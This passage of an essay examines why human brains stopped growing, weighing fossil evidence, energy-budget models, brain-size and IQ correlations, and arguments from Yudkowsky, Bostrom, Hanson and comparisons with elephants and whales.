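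### Have brains shrunk in the last few thousand years?

In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues proposed that human brains shrank between about 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. They analyzed data from nearly 1,000 skulls, using a statistical method that estimates when a trend changes. They proposed that as societies grew, people could share knowledge and divide up tasks, so each person didn't need as large a brain. They compared this with ants, whose brains have become smaller in some highly social species and larger in others.

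Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the skulls in 2022 and found no decrease. Villmoare said in a statement from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where he works, that brain size had not changed in 30,000 years, "and probably not in 300,000 years". He and Grabowski pointed out that most of the skulls were from living or very recent people, with few from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. To stop the recent skulls from dominating the result, they averaged the measurements within each century and analysed the averages.

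DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that this gives a century with one skull as much influence as a century with hundreds, so a single unusual skull can hide a trend. They added 13 skulls from the sparse period and removed a disputed 19th-century collection. Average brain size still fell by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres between the Ice Age and today. They listed 19 studies from the past 90 years that had reported a decrease, which averaged 8.5%.

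Average brain volume has probably decreased since the Ice Age. There would be no decrease if living people averaged about 1,450 cubic centimetres, but the large surveys that both sides cite give averages between 1,308 and 1,392. Part of the difference could still come from the choice of skulls, since the Ice Age sample is small and may include too many men, who have larger brains on average.

The date of the decrease is much less certain. The 2023 reply compares skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago and finds a clear difference, but the same test would also find one if the decrease had begun 10,000 years ago. If Stibel's date of 15,000 years ago is right, the decrease began before farming and cities.

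The cause is uncertain too. Human bodies also became smaller after the Ice Age, which may account for some of the decrease. DeSilva and colleagues note that brains shrank in cattle, pigs, llamas and other domesticated animals over the last 10,000 years. Storing knowledge in books cannot explain the decrease in those animals. Whatever the cause, if brains are shrinking, a hard upper limit is no longer what determines their size.

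Fossil skulls are better evidence of what happened than of why. Hubbe and Harvati found that random drift and long-run stability explain the shape of hominin braincases better than steady selection does, but they had only eight groups of fossils to compare. The University of Tübingen announced in *Exploring the evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction* (2026) that natural selection cannot explain the trends. That goes too far, because natural selection can also produce stability by removing individuals with unusually large or small brains, as we would expect if trade-offs set an optimum size.

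### Growing a brain on a budget

Researchers can also investigate the cause by simulating it. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models how a female divides her energy as she grows up, treating her body as brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Based on measurements of real tissue, the model assumes that her brain uses about 10 watts per kilogram and the rest of her body uses about 1 watt per kilogram.

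Her energy budget depends on her body size and her skill at getting food. She first uses energy to maintain her existing tissue, then uses the rest to grow. Energy that goes into her brain can't go into her body or her reproductive tissue. But the brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more food later. The researchers calculated which pattern of growth would give her the most offspring over her lifetime.

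She can face four kinds of challenge when getting food. The table shows which mix of these challenges produced brains and bodies closest to those of each species.

| Challenge | Example | *H. sapiens* | Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | 80% |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | 20% |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a rival | 0% | 0% |
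| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% | 0% |

Ecological challenges favoured large brains because each female had to rely on her own skill. Cooperation favoured smaller brains because she could rely partly on her partner's skill. Competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, but the brains used so much energy that their size did not settle at the human level.

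Human-sized brains also required that people keep benefiting from learning after they became skilled. If a good forager gains almost nothing by learning more, a larger brain soon stops being worthwhile. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could prevent this, because a skilled person can keep learning what others have discovered.

The researchers got the percentages in the table by trying many mixtures and keeping those that best matched the known brain and body sizes, not by observing how anyone lived. The model has 26 adjustable values, only about half of them estimated from data, so a different set of assumptions might match the fossils equally well. It also doesn't represent culture explicitly and only has a setting for how quickly the rewards of learning diminish.

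In the model, human brain size is an optimum set by trade-offs. An adult's skill is proportional to her brain mass once she has finished learning, so a larger brain would still make her more skilled. Growth stops because the extra skill would bring in too little food to justify the energy. This result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that her efficiency at getting food can't exceed 1, which means that extra skill eventually had to stop bringing in much more food. The model therefore doesn't show whether this happened in real hominins.

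### What does "selected for" mean?

The 2018 model calculated only where evolution would end. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used nearly the same model to follow evolution one mutation at a time. He started with a female whose brain and body were like an australopithecine's, and changed the challenges and the rewards of learning to those that suited *H. sapiens*. These changes immediately increased brain size to about 0.6 kilograms, and it then evolved to about 1.3 kilograms.

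He concluded that selection had not acted directly on brain size at all. In the model, a female's fertility depends only on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed. Direct selection can therefore act only on follicles. Brain size evolves according to this rule, simplified from his equation:

change in brain size = supply of mutations × the sum, over all ages, of (genetic link between brain size and follicles × direct selection on follicles)

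If the genetic link is zero at every age, brain size does not change. The link exists when the same mutations affect both traits.

Suppose a mutation gives a girl a slightly larger brain. Where food is hard to find and learning is well rewarded, she becomes a better forager and can support more follicles at 30, though she may have fewer at 15. If she has more children overall, the mutation spreads. Where extra skill brings in no extra food, the larger brain takes energy from her follicles and the mutation disappears. Follicles increase fertility equally in both places, so the outcomes differ because of how a larger brain affects her follicles.

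Most people would say that selection favoured larger brains because they led to more children. González-Forero calls this total selection, which includes indirect effects. He reserves direct selection for traits that affect survival or fertility without going through another trait. In his model, total selection favoured larger brains at first, but slightly favoured smaller ones by the time brains reached human size.

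In the model, a larger brain still evolves because it is useful, so the claim that the human brain evolved as a by-product is less surprising than it sounds. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that direct selection had to act on follicles alone because of how the model defines survival and fertility. If cleverer females in the model were also better at avoiding leopards, direct selection would act on their skill as well.

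They also cite evidence that some genes are active in both the brain and the reproductive organs. This makes a genetic link plausible, but it does not show that mutations for larger brains made ancient women more fertile.

### What does "constrained" mean?

In González-Forero's model, the constraints are the rules by which a body turns energy into brain, follicles and other tissue. These rules determine which combinations of traits are possible, so they can cause brains to grow as well as stop them growing. This differs from the usual meaning of an evolutionary constraint, which is something that prevents a change selection favours, as a narrow birth canal might prevent larger heads.

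Brain evolution can be compared to a hiker who always wants to go higher but has to stay on a trail. Her height on the mountain stands for fertility, her distance east for brain size, and the trail for the rules of growth. The trail may take her a long way east, although she has no interest in going east. She stops at its highest point, even if the mountain continues above her. Harder foraging and better rewards for learning move the trail, so she stops somewhere else on the same mountain.

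Saying that a constraint stopped brain growth could therefore mean either that a barrier such as the birth canal blocked it or that no available mutation would further increase the number of offspring. The energy demands of a larger brain matter in the second case because they help determine the path evolution can take.

In the model, brain growth can also slow without any new obstacle. In the run for *H. sapiens*, brain size levels off and then falls by about 20 grams, even though the challenges and rewards stay the same after the initial change. A warmer climate is therefore not needed to explain a slowdown, though it could still have contributed to one.

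The model is less reliable about dates. If we assume, for illustration, that each step lasts 11,500 years, the small decrease begins about 180,000 years ago, much earlier than in the fossils. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size within about 1.1 million years of the start, whereas real ones took much longer. The simulated brains of *H. habilis* fluctuate between 400 and nearly 1,000 grams before settling. The outcome also depends on the starting point, and under the *H. sapiens* conditions some small-bodied ancestors eventually lose their brains altogether.

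González-Forero says the model shows why human brain size could have evolved, not why it did. For simplicity, it includes only females, who reproduce by making copies of themselves. It also gives newborns of every species the brain and body size of a modern human baby and does not let either evolve, so it cannot test whether difficult births helped stop brain growth.

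## Are people with larger brains more intelligent?

The growth models assume that a larger brain makes its owner more skilled. If that were false, hominins would have gained little from a wider birth canal or a richer diet, because the extra brain tissue these allowed would have added no ability. Researchers can check this assumption in living people by comparing brain scans with intelligence test scores.

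On average, people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. This is also true among siblings who grew up together, so family background does not fully explain the pattern.

### How the estimates fell

Researchers measure the link with a correlation, which is 0 if brain volume and test scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. An early MRI study of 20 healthy men, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51, but larger samples have given lower figures. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) compares three earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, with a larger new one. The earlier three are by McDaniel (2005), Pietschnig and others (2015), and Gignac and Bates (2017).

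| Meta-analysis | People | Correlation | Adjusted for narrow samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Pietschnig, 2015 | About 8,000 | 0.24 | No |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Pietschnig, 2022, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 | No |
| Pietschnig, 2022, healthy people | 9,057 | 0.29 | Yes |

The adjustment corrects for samples whose members are too alike. If a study tests only university students, their scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation comes out lower than it would in the whole population. Some of the apparent fall since 2005 comes from comparing adjusted figures with unadjusted ones. When both figures are adjusted, the estimate falls only from 0.33 to 0.29.

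The rest of the fall probably has to do with which results researchers published. A small study can find a strong correlation by luck, and striking results are more likely to reach a journal. In the data for the 2015 meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones, according to Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*

Pietschnig and colleagues also recalculated the correlation in 432 defensible ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. They regard their own estimate as an upper limit because of the selective reporting. Poor intelligence tests, however, make the correlation look weaker than it is, because their scores are noisy. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 in studies that used the best tests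 and 0.19 in studies that used good ones.

Nave and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance to avoid selective reporting. They compared brain size, measured from scans of 13,608 UK Biobank participants over 40, with scores on a 13-question reasoning test that had a two-minute limit. They controlled for sex, age and height, since taller people tend to have larger brains and score slightly higher. They also controlled for genetic ancestry, which can reflect differences in where and how people live. The correlation between brain size and test score was 0.19, and it stayed the same when they replaced the genetic controls with each person's birthplace and the poverty of their neighbourhood.

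A two-minute test is a crude measure, and people who took it more than once often got rather different scores. After correcting for this, Nave and colleagues estimated the correlation at up to 0.25. Another analysis of UK Biobank, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, estimated general intelligence from what four different tests had in common and found a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 people (reported in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*).

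The largest recent study, *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), included 38,379 people from three British groups. It measured the cortex instead of the whole brain and found a similar link of 0.18 between total cortical volume and general intelligence. But 36,744 of these people also came from UK Biobank, so the big modern studies are largely based on the same volunteers, who are middle-aged or older and better off than average.

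### What a correlation of 0.2 means

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a correlation of 0.2, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 0.2 × 15 = 3 points above average. Brain volume is associated with 4% of the variation in scores, which is the square of the correlation (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows how often the larger-brained of two randomly chosen people would have the higher IQ. A figure of 50% would mean that brain size doesn't help predict which of them that is.

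| Correlation | Extra IQ points for one standard deviation more brain | Variation explained | Larger brain has higher IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1% | 53% of pairs |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 16% | 63% |

Brain size is therefore nearly useless for guessing how intelligent a particular person is. According to Scientific American's *Don't Brag about Your Large Brain, Pres. Trump*, Albert Einstein's brain was slightly larger than two and a half pints, or about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is below average. One of the largest brains on record belonged to Edward Rulloff, a serial killer.

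In Nave's sample, the standard deviation of brain volume works out to about 145 cubic centimetres. With an average of 1,330 cubic centimetres, 95% of adults would have brains between roughly 1,040 and 1,620. A few people have brains of around 1,900. For each additional 100 cubic centimetres, people in Nave's sample scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a test, or about 2 IQ points, and had 0.4 more years of schooling, on average.

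Brain size could have a large effect on ability and still explain a low percentage of the variation among people, partly because human brains differ so little in size. One standard deviation is only about 11% of the average. Similarly, height would explain little of the variation in skill among basketball players within a few centimetres of each other, even though they would beat a team of children.

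The difference between men and women shows that brain size can also vary without much effect on intelligence. In Nave's sample, men's brains were roughly 180 cubic centimetres larger than women's. If that extra volume had the same effect as it does among people of the same sex, men would score nearly 4 points higher on average. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences in average intelligence. Other features of the brain, such as women's thicker cortex, probably make up for the difference in size.

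### Comparing siblings

Brain size and test scores could be correlated without either affecting the other. Children in richer families may eat better, which helps their brains grow, and go to better schools, which raises their scores. The Transmitter's *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage* reports that in scans of roughly 12,000 American children, socioeconomic differences accounted for 16% of the variation in how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The study measured connections and cortical thickness, not total brain volume.

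Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share parents, a home and usually a school. If family background explained the whole correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would be no more likely to have the higher score.

The first comparisons between siblings seemed to show no link between brain size and intelligence. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* found a correlation of essentially zero among 36 pairs. But with so few pairs, the margin of error is about 0.33 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2.

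Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used much larger samples. The sibling with the larger brain did tend to score higher, whether the researchers measured brain volume by MRI or used head circumference as a substitute. Within families, the correlation for head circumference was 0.19, a little below the 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found among healthy people in general. Family background may therefore explain some of the ordinary correlation, but probably not most of it.

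A study of German twins found no link between head size at birth and later intelligence test scores. Dolan (2026), in *Differences in birthweight between twins predict later intelligence test scores*, reports that Robert Eves and colleagues compared 2,098 pairs. The twin who was heavier at birth for the length of the pregnancy scored slightly higher at a median age of 12, but the twin with the larger head did not. About 60% of the twins had no record of head size, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Over 70% of an adult's brain volume develops after birth, so a newborn's head size is a poor guide to the size of the adult brain.

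### Does size itself make the difference?

Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores, such as a childhood illness. Thinking could also affect brain size, since learning can change the brain. Genetic studies help because neither illness nor learning can change which genes a person inherited.

Lee and Morris (2025) review this evidence. Each parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one at random, so each conception resembles a small randomised experiment. If a larger brain raises intelligence, then any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores, at least slightly. But a variant that raises test scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could improve thinking in some other way, such as by changing how synapses work.

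One 2020 study fits this pattern. The researchers found 24 genetic variants with a clear link to brain volume, and for all 24, the version that went with a larger brain also went with a higher IQ. The chance of getting 24 heads in 24 coin tosses is about one in 17 million. But of 243 variants with a clear link to IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction.

But the match weakened when larger studies added more variants for brain size. If size itself raised intelligence, the new variants should have fitted the pattern too. Lee and Morris still think a causal link is probable, but suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. In that case, relaxing a limit on brain size would have helped hominins only if the extra space held more of those neurons.

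Genes for a larger brain may also have a drawback. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, a genetic study of 79,174 people, found that people with Parkinson's disease had larger skull volumes than people without it, and that variants for a larger volume were associated with a higher risk of the disease. The researchers could not rule out another explanation for the link. Parkinson's mostly affects people after they have had children, so even a real effect would have done little to stop larger brains from evolving.

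### From ordinary brains to much larger ones

Within the ordinary range of brain sizes, people with larger brains still score slightly higher on average, with no sign of a ceiling. If the trend of 2.1 IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres continued beyond that range, doubling the average brain would add about 28 points.

The same calculation gives an absurd answer for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about 925 cubic centimetres smaller than a human's, so it would score only 19 IQ points below the average person, but people with an IQ of 81 can talk, cook and hold down a job. The trend among living people clearly doesn't capture most of the difference in intelligence between the two species, either because the effect of size is not a straight line or because human brains are also organised differently. The trend is no more reliable for a brain twice the size of ours, which would be about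 nine standard deviations above the average size and would need proportionally more wiring.

The trend may not even extend to the largest human brains today. In Nave's data, the link seemed weaker or absent among people with the largest and smallest brains. Few people are at either extreme, so this could be chance.

Unusually large brains are also a poor guide to what a healthy larger brain could do. Some people with very large brains come from large-headed families and are healthy. In others, a disorder has made the brain overgrow, which is called megalencephaly. Mutations in genes that control cell growth are one cause, and many people with the condition have seizures or learning disabilities. The mutations can also disturb how neurons form and connect, so these problems don't show that a large brain works badly. If brains had evolved to be larger over thousands of generations, selection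 would have removed variants that did this much harm.

The correlation relates brain size to test scores, not to survival or reproduction. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain might have given an Ice Age mother an ability worth 2 points on a modern test, while requiring another 23 kilocalories a day. Nobody has measured whether such a small difference in ability would have helped her find the extra food.

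## Is human intelligence held down by costs, or had more of it stopped paying?

A slightly larger brain probably makes a person slightly more able, but it also needs more food and makes birth a little riskier. Human brains may have stopped growing because those drawbacks were heavy, or because a forager had little left to gain from being cleverer. Either could explain the brain size people have today. If large brains needed less food and made birth less risky, we would expect brains to grow larger under the first explanation but change little under the second.

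### One brain size, three explanations

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose brains average 1.35 litres, close to the real figure, and each litre of brain takes away a fixed amount of fitness through hunger, difficult births and slow growth. Suppose also that each doubling of brain size adds the same benefit:

benefit = *b* × ln(*s*)

cost = *c* × *s*

Here *s* is brain size in litres, ln is the natural logarithm, *b* measures how useful brains are and *c* is the fitness lost per litre of brain. At size *s*, a little more brain raises fitness by *b* ÷ *s* per litre and reduces it by *c* per litre. Brains stop evolving to be larger when the two are equal, at *s* = *b* ÷ *c*. If *b* is 13.5 and *c* is 10, that is 1.35 litres. If food becomes plentiful and *c* falls to 5, brains evolve to 2.7 litres.

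Now suppose the benefit levels off instead:

benefit = *b* × (1 − e^(−*s* ÷ *k*))

If *k* is 0.3 litres, each additional 0.3 litres of brain adds 63% of the remaining benefit. With *b* at about 270 and the original cost, the best size is again 1.35 litres. A brain that large already provides 99% of the maximum benefit, so halving the cost raises the best size only to 1.56 litres.

Finally, if there is a hard limit at 1.35 litres, such as a birth canal that can't evolve to be wider, easier access to food would make no difference to brain size. Without the limit, brains would grow until the drawbacks of further growth equalled the benefits, which could happen at 1.4 litres or at 5.

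| Change | Each doubling adds the same benefit | Benefit levels off | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 litres | 1.35 litres | 1.35 litres |
| Brain costs half as much | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Brain costs a tenth as much | 13.5 | 2.04 | 1.35 |
| Hard limit disappears | No limit to remove | No limit to remove | Larger, by an unknown amount |

On both benefit curves, selection stops enlarging the brain before the benefits run out, as long as brain tissue costs anything. The answer therefore depends on how much benefit remains beyond that point. At the original cost, doubling a 1.35-litre brain takes away 13.5 units of fitness. It adds 9.4 units if every doubling brings the same benefit, but only 3.0 if the benefit levels off. Making the brain ten times as large would add 31 units on the first curve and still only 3 on the second.

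Fossil skulls can't show which curve is right, because they record brain size but not how much a large brain benefited its owner. Hominins found richer food and got more help with their children, which made large brains easier to support, and their brains grew. That might have helped us choose between the curves, but over the same period hominins also made better tools and learned more from each other, so the benefits of a large brain probably changed too.

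### What growing brains imply about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to infer something about the benefits of greater intelligence from the fact that hominin brains grew at all. He wanted to know whether an AI that improved its own design would gain a lot or a little from each improvement. Human evolution is one of the few cases in which thinking ability has increased greatly.

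Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which an animal can use in any organ. If a little more ATP would add more to fitness in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems. This would continue until a little more ATP added equally to fitness in both.

If a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and the animal has little use for more thinking, its brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a room that is already as bright as its owner wants, where more efficient bulbs just reduce the electricity bill. But cheaper light can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

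Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky believes they also became more efficient. He argues that if larger brains had brought strongly diminishing gains in thinking, or better thinking had brought strongly diminishing gains in fitness, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. He concludes that both gains must have been considerable.

The simple model shows how much this argument would establish. The table gives the best brain size if each litre of brain could do twice as much work at the same cost. It also includes a third curve, on which the benefit rises with the square root of brain size, so returns diminish more slowly than on the other two.

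| How the benefit rises | Size before | Size after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of brain size | 1.35 litres | 2.70 litres |
| By the same amount with each doubling | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Towards a maximum | 1.35 | 0.78 |

If greater efficiency alone made brains grow, the benefit must have diminished more slowly than on either of the original curves, at least at the sizes hominins passed through. That would be a strong conclusion, but it assumes that efficiency was the main change.

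Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning the ways in which brain circuits process information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an enlarged *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he would expect evolution to have produced humans much sooner. But brains could also have grown slowly because getting food, giving birth and raising children became easier only slowly. The larger human energy budget could have supported a larger brain without any improvement in efficiency.

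Culture could have had the same effect. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents mathematical models in which culture drives the evolution of larger brains. When neighbours know more that is worth learning, a brain of the same design becomes more useful. In the simple model, *b* rises, and so does the best brain size.

González-Forero's simulations of hominin evolution also depended on a change in the benefits. The returns from learning diminished strongly in the runs that best matched four species, including *Australopithecus afarensis*, but only weakly in the runs that best matched the other three, including *Homo sapiens*. This fits Yudkowsky's view that larger brains became more worthwhile, though in the simulations the change came from what there was to learn, not from more efficient brains.

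The idea that energy must be worth the same in every organ assumes that mutations can move a little energy from one organ to another without changing anything else. If development rules out such mutations, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think it can, a little more energy could be worth more in the brain than in the gut.

### Two concessions

Yudkowsky does not claim that the same returns continued up to the present. He accepts that the birth canal explains why nobody is born with a head three times the usual size, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent. But he doubts that human heads are already at this limit. Some people have heads well above average size and their mothers survive the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution.

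He also accepts that the returns may have levelled off so much that greater efficiency has lately made brains smaller. This could be one reason brains have shrunk since the Ice Age. It would not mean people had become less intelligent, because a smaller brain could do the same thinking or more.

These concessions limit what we can infer from human brain size. If selection no longer favoured larger brains, either a larger brain added less intelligence than before, or added intelligence improved reproductive success less than before. Yudkowsky points out that we can't tell from the evidence which of these happened.

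Experiments on guppies show that greater mental ability does not always improve survival. Large-brained females bred by Kotrschal and colleagues did better on a learning task, and in a later experiment large-brained males were quicker to find their way through a maze to females. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that survival around predators depended on brain size only in females. Males apparently gained a mental advantage that did not help them with this particular danger.

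Large-brained guppies also had fewer offspring. An experimenter who protected them could produce cleverer fish that would lose out to ordinary ones in a stream. Their mental advantage depends on the task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females from the same breeding programme learned a rule that kept reversing. Two generations earlier, the large-brained lines had 11.9% more neurons than the small-brained ones.

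### Why haven't people evolved to be smarter already?

If a drug or genetic change could usefully increase human intelligence, why hasn't evolution already produced the same improvement? Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). They meant it as a practical test for proposals to improve on healthy human biology, in which someone who proposes an improvement should be able to explain why people don't already have it.

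They accept three kinds of explanation:

- Conditions have changed, so a trait that was harmful to foragers may be useful now.
- People want things that evolution did not favour. They may value music or mathematics even if neither leads to more children.
- Evolution could not produce the trait, because it lacked a material or technique that engineers have.

The brain is their main example of changed conditions. A brain that burned more energy was a serious burden for a forager who was often short of food, but many people now eat more than they need and would be glad to burn more calories. Caesareans allow babies with larger heads to be born safely. A longer childhood is also less dangerous than it was, since far fewer children now die. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, could pass the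 test.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, adds that modern life rewards different abilities. Reading and arithmetic are too recent for much selection to have acted on them specifically. People today might therefore gain from a brain that handled symbols better but was worse at recognising smells or remembering landmarks, a trade that might have left a forager worse off.

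A drug that reduced the need for sleep might not pass this test. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now, but it also does other things for the body that researchers do not fully understand. Losing those could have serious drawbacks that extra food could not make up for.

The challenge is good at exposing claims of an improvement without drawbacks. If a larger brain had been useful to foragers and had no drawbacks, selection would probably have produced it. But a changed condition only explains why an improvement might now be possible, not whether it would be large. In the simple model, halving the cost of the brain doubles its best size on one curve and enlarges it by 15% on the other, and both results meet the challenge.

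The 2021 chapter also gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability, which is higher than large modern samples suggest. Caesareans may have done less to make larger adult brains possible than the chapter implies, because most human brain growth happens after birth.

### Trade-offs between mental abilities

The burden on the rest of the body may not be the only limit on human intelligence, because having more of a mental ability can also make thinking worse. Persistence is one example. Suppose a forager is picking berries from a bush that holds 100. The berries get harder to find as she picks, so every five minutes she gets half of those left. The next bush is a ten-minute walk away.

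| Minutes at each bush | Berries picked per bush | Berries per minute, including the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 75 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 88 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 98 | 2.5 |

Greater persistence would bring her more food if she usually gives up after five minutes, but less if she already stays for ten. Drugs that increase attention seem to have a similar effect. Stimulants such as modafinil tend to help people who do poorly on a task, but often do little for those who already do well, or even make them perform worse.

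Abilities may also interfere with each other. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man who could remember almost anything but found faces hard to recognise, because a face looked different to him whenever its expression changed. Forgetting details may help other people notice what stays the same. Geneticists have improved the memory of laboratory mice with a small genetic change. If better memory had no drawbacks, we might expect wild animals to have evolved it.

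On this view, evolution has found a good balance, and any large gain in one ability would bring a larger loss in another. If so, we don't need hunger or childbirth to explain why people are not more intelligent.

This is a good reason to doubt that a pill could make everyone cleverer, but a weaker reason to think a larger brain would be useless. The trade-offs arise in a brain of a given size, and a larger one might have room for both the details of a face and whatever stays the same. Persistence is also a special case, because each task has a best level of it. A more intelligent forager might be better at judging when to leave a bush, rather than staying longer at every one.

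People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. We would expect the opposite if most differences in ability came from strengthening one skill at the expense of the rest. A balance of skills that suited foragers also may not suit people who live differently. Bostrom and colleagues point out that foragers had to keep watching for predators and enemies, whereas office workers have to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours.

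### Intelligence before cheap energy

The economist Robin Hanson suggests that great intelligence had limited value until recently. In *Whence Better Brains?*, a response to the Scientific American article on the physical limits of brains, he argues that the main human advantage over other primates is culture, which large primate brains could support after only minor changes in organisation. He thinks the most intelligent people probably owe most of their advantage to brain tissue that uses more energy. If so, high intelligence would have brought large advantages only once energy became easy to obtain.

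Hanson calls this his best guess, and he gives no measurements of how much energy the brains of more and less intelligent people use. His account also may not count against the idea that costs held intelligence down. If clever brains became worthwhile when energy became plentiful, then scarce energy was what had kept them from being worthwhile before. Much the same happens in the simple model when *c* falls.

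Cheap energy could also have made intelligence more valuable by powering engines and factories that let engineers do more with good ideas. In that case, intelligence had little use among foragers even if they could easily feed a clever brain, and its benefits have since increased. Hanson's account does not distinguish between these possibilities.

He also notes that more intelligent people now tend to choose to have fewer children. Larger brains may therefore not evolve even if intelligence has become much more useful.

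### Elephants and whales

Very large animals seem to offer a natural test of what happens when energy and birth do little to limit brain size. A blue whale weighing 100 tonnes has a brain of about 7 kilograms. By Kleiber's law, its body uses roughly 390,000 kilocalories a day at rest. Even if its brain used as much energy per gram as a human's, which is probably an overestimate, it would use about 1,600 kilocalories a day, or 0.4% of the total. Doubling the brain would add only another 0.4%, and the birth canal of so large an animal could hardly prevent it.

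Whales have not evolved brains of 50 or 100 kilograms. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans and seem to have stopped there. If brain size levelled off in separate lineages at broadly similar numbers of neurons, larger brains may have stopped being useful in all of them. One reason might be that signals travel slowly across a large brain. Another might be that an animal can take in information and act on it only so fast, however large its brain.

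The elephant is a poor example because most of its neurons are outside the part of the brain that matters for this comparison. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant.

| | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
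| Cortical neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface | 10,752 | 80,064 |

The elephant's cerebellum contained 97.5% of its neurons, probably in part to control the trunk. According to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*, the trunk contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle fibre. The elephant's cortex had more than twice the mass of a human's but only a third as many neurons. Matching the human number at the elephant's density would take more than 8 kilograms of cortex instead of 2.8.

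If neurons in the cortex matter most for general intelligence, the elephant doesn't show what happens beyond the human level, because it has fewer of them than humans do. But the importance of cortical neurons is still a hypothesis. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together were the best guide to mental ability, and elephants have far more of those in total than we do.

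Brain size lags behind body size as mammals get larger, and energy does not seem to explain why. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) compared 1,504 mammal species. For the same percentage increase in body mass, brain mass increased about 44% less in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Neither basal metabolic rate, for which data were available in 572 of the species, nor the efficiency of the brain's connections, in 104 of them, accounted for this. Birds showed the same pattern, so the cause is probably not specific to the mammal brain.

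Venditti and colleagues do not know the cause. Larger animals may gain less from extra brain tissue, which would fit the argument from whales. But *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* cites signs of similar curves in metabolic rate, food intake and number of offspring. The pattern may therefore have more to do with large bodies than with the usefulness of large brains.

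The whale remains the best example of an animal that apparently had enough energy for a much larger brain but did not evolve one. A larger brain may have had other drawbacks, since large-brained mammals tend to grow up and breed more slowly. But the whale may also have had little use for more intelligence in its environment. A blue whale feeds by filtering small animals from the water. It has no hands and can't make tools, store food or light a fire. An idea that would feed a human family through the winter would not help a whale, so further increases in brain size could stop being worthwhile in whales well before they did in hominins.

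Another argument is that a brain can learn only from its owner's experience, so beyond some size, extra neurons might have too little to learn from. Some people suspect that the human brain is already large for the length of a human life, because the best size for an artificial neural network depends on how much training data it has. But nobody knows how to convert years of seeing, touching and talking into the units used for a network's data, and any estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even if more experience would help people more than extra neurons would, the neurons could still help somewhat.

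### Thinking ability and practical power

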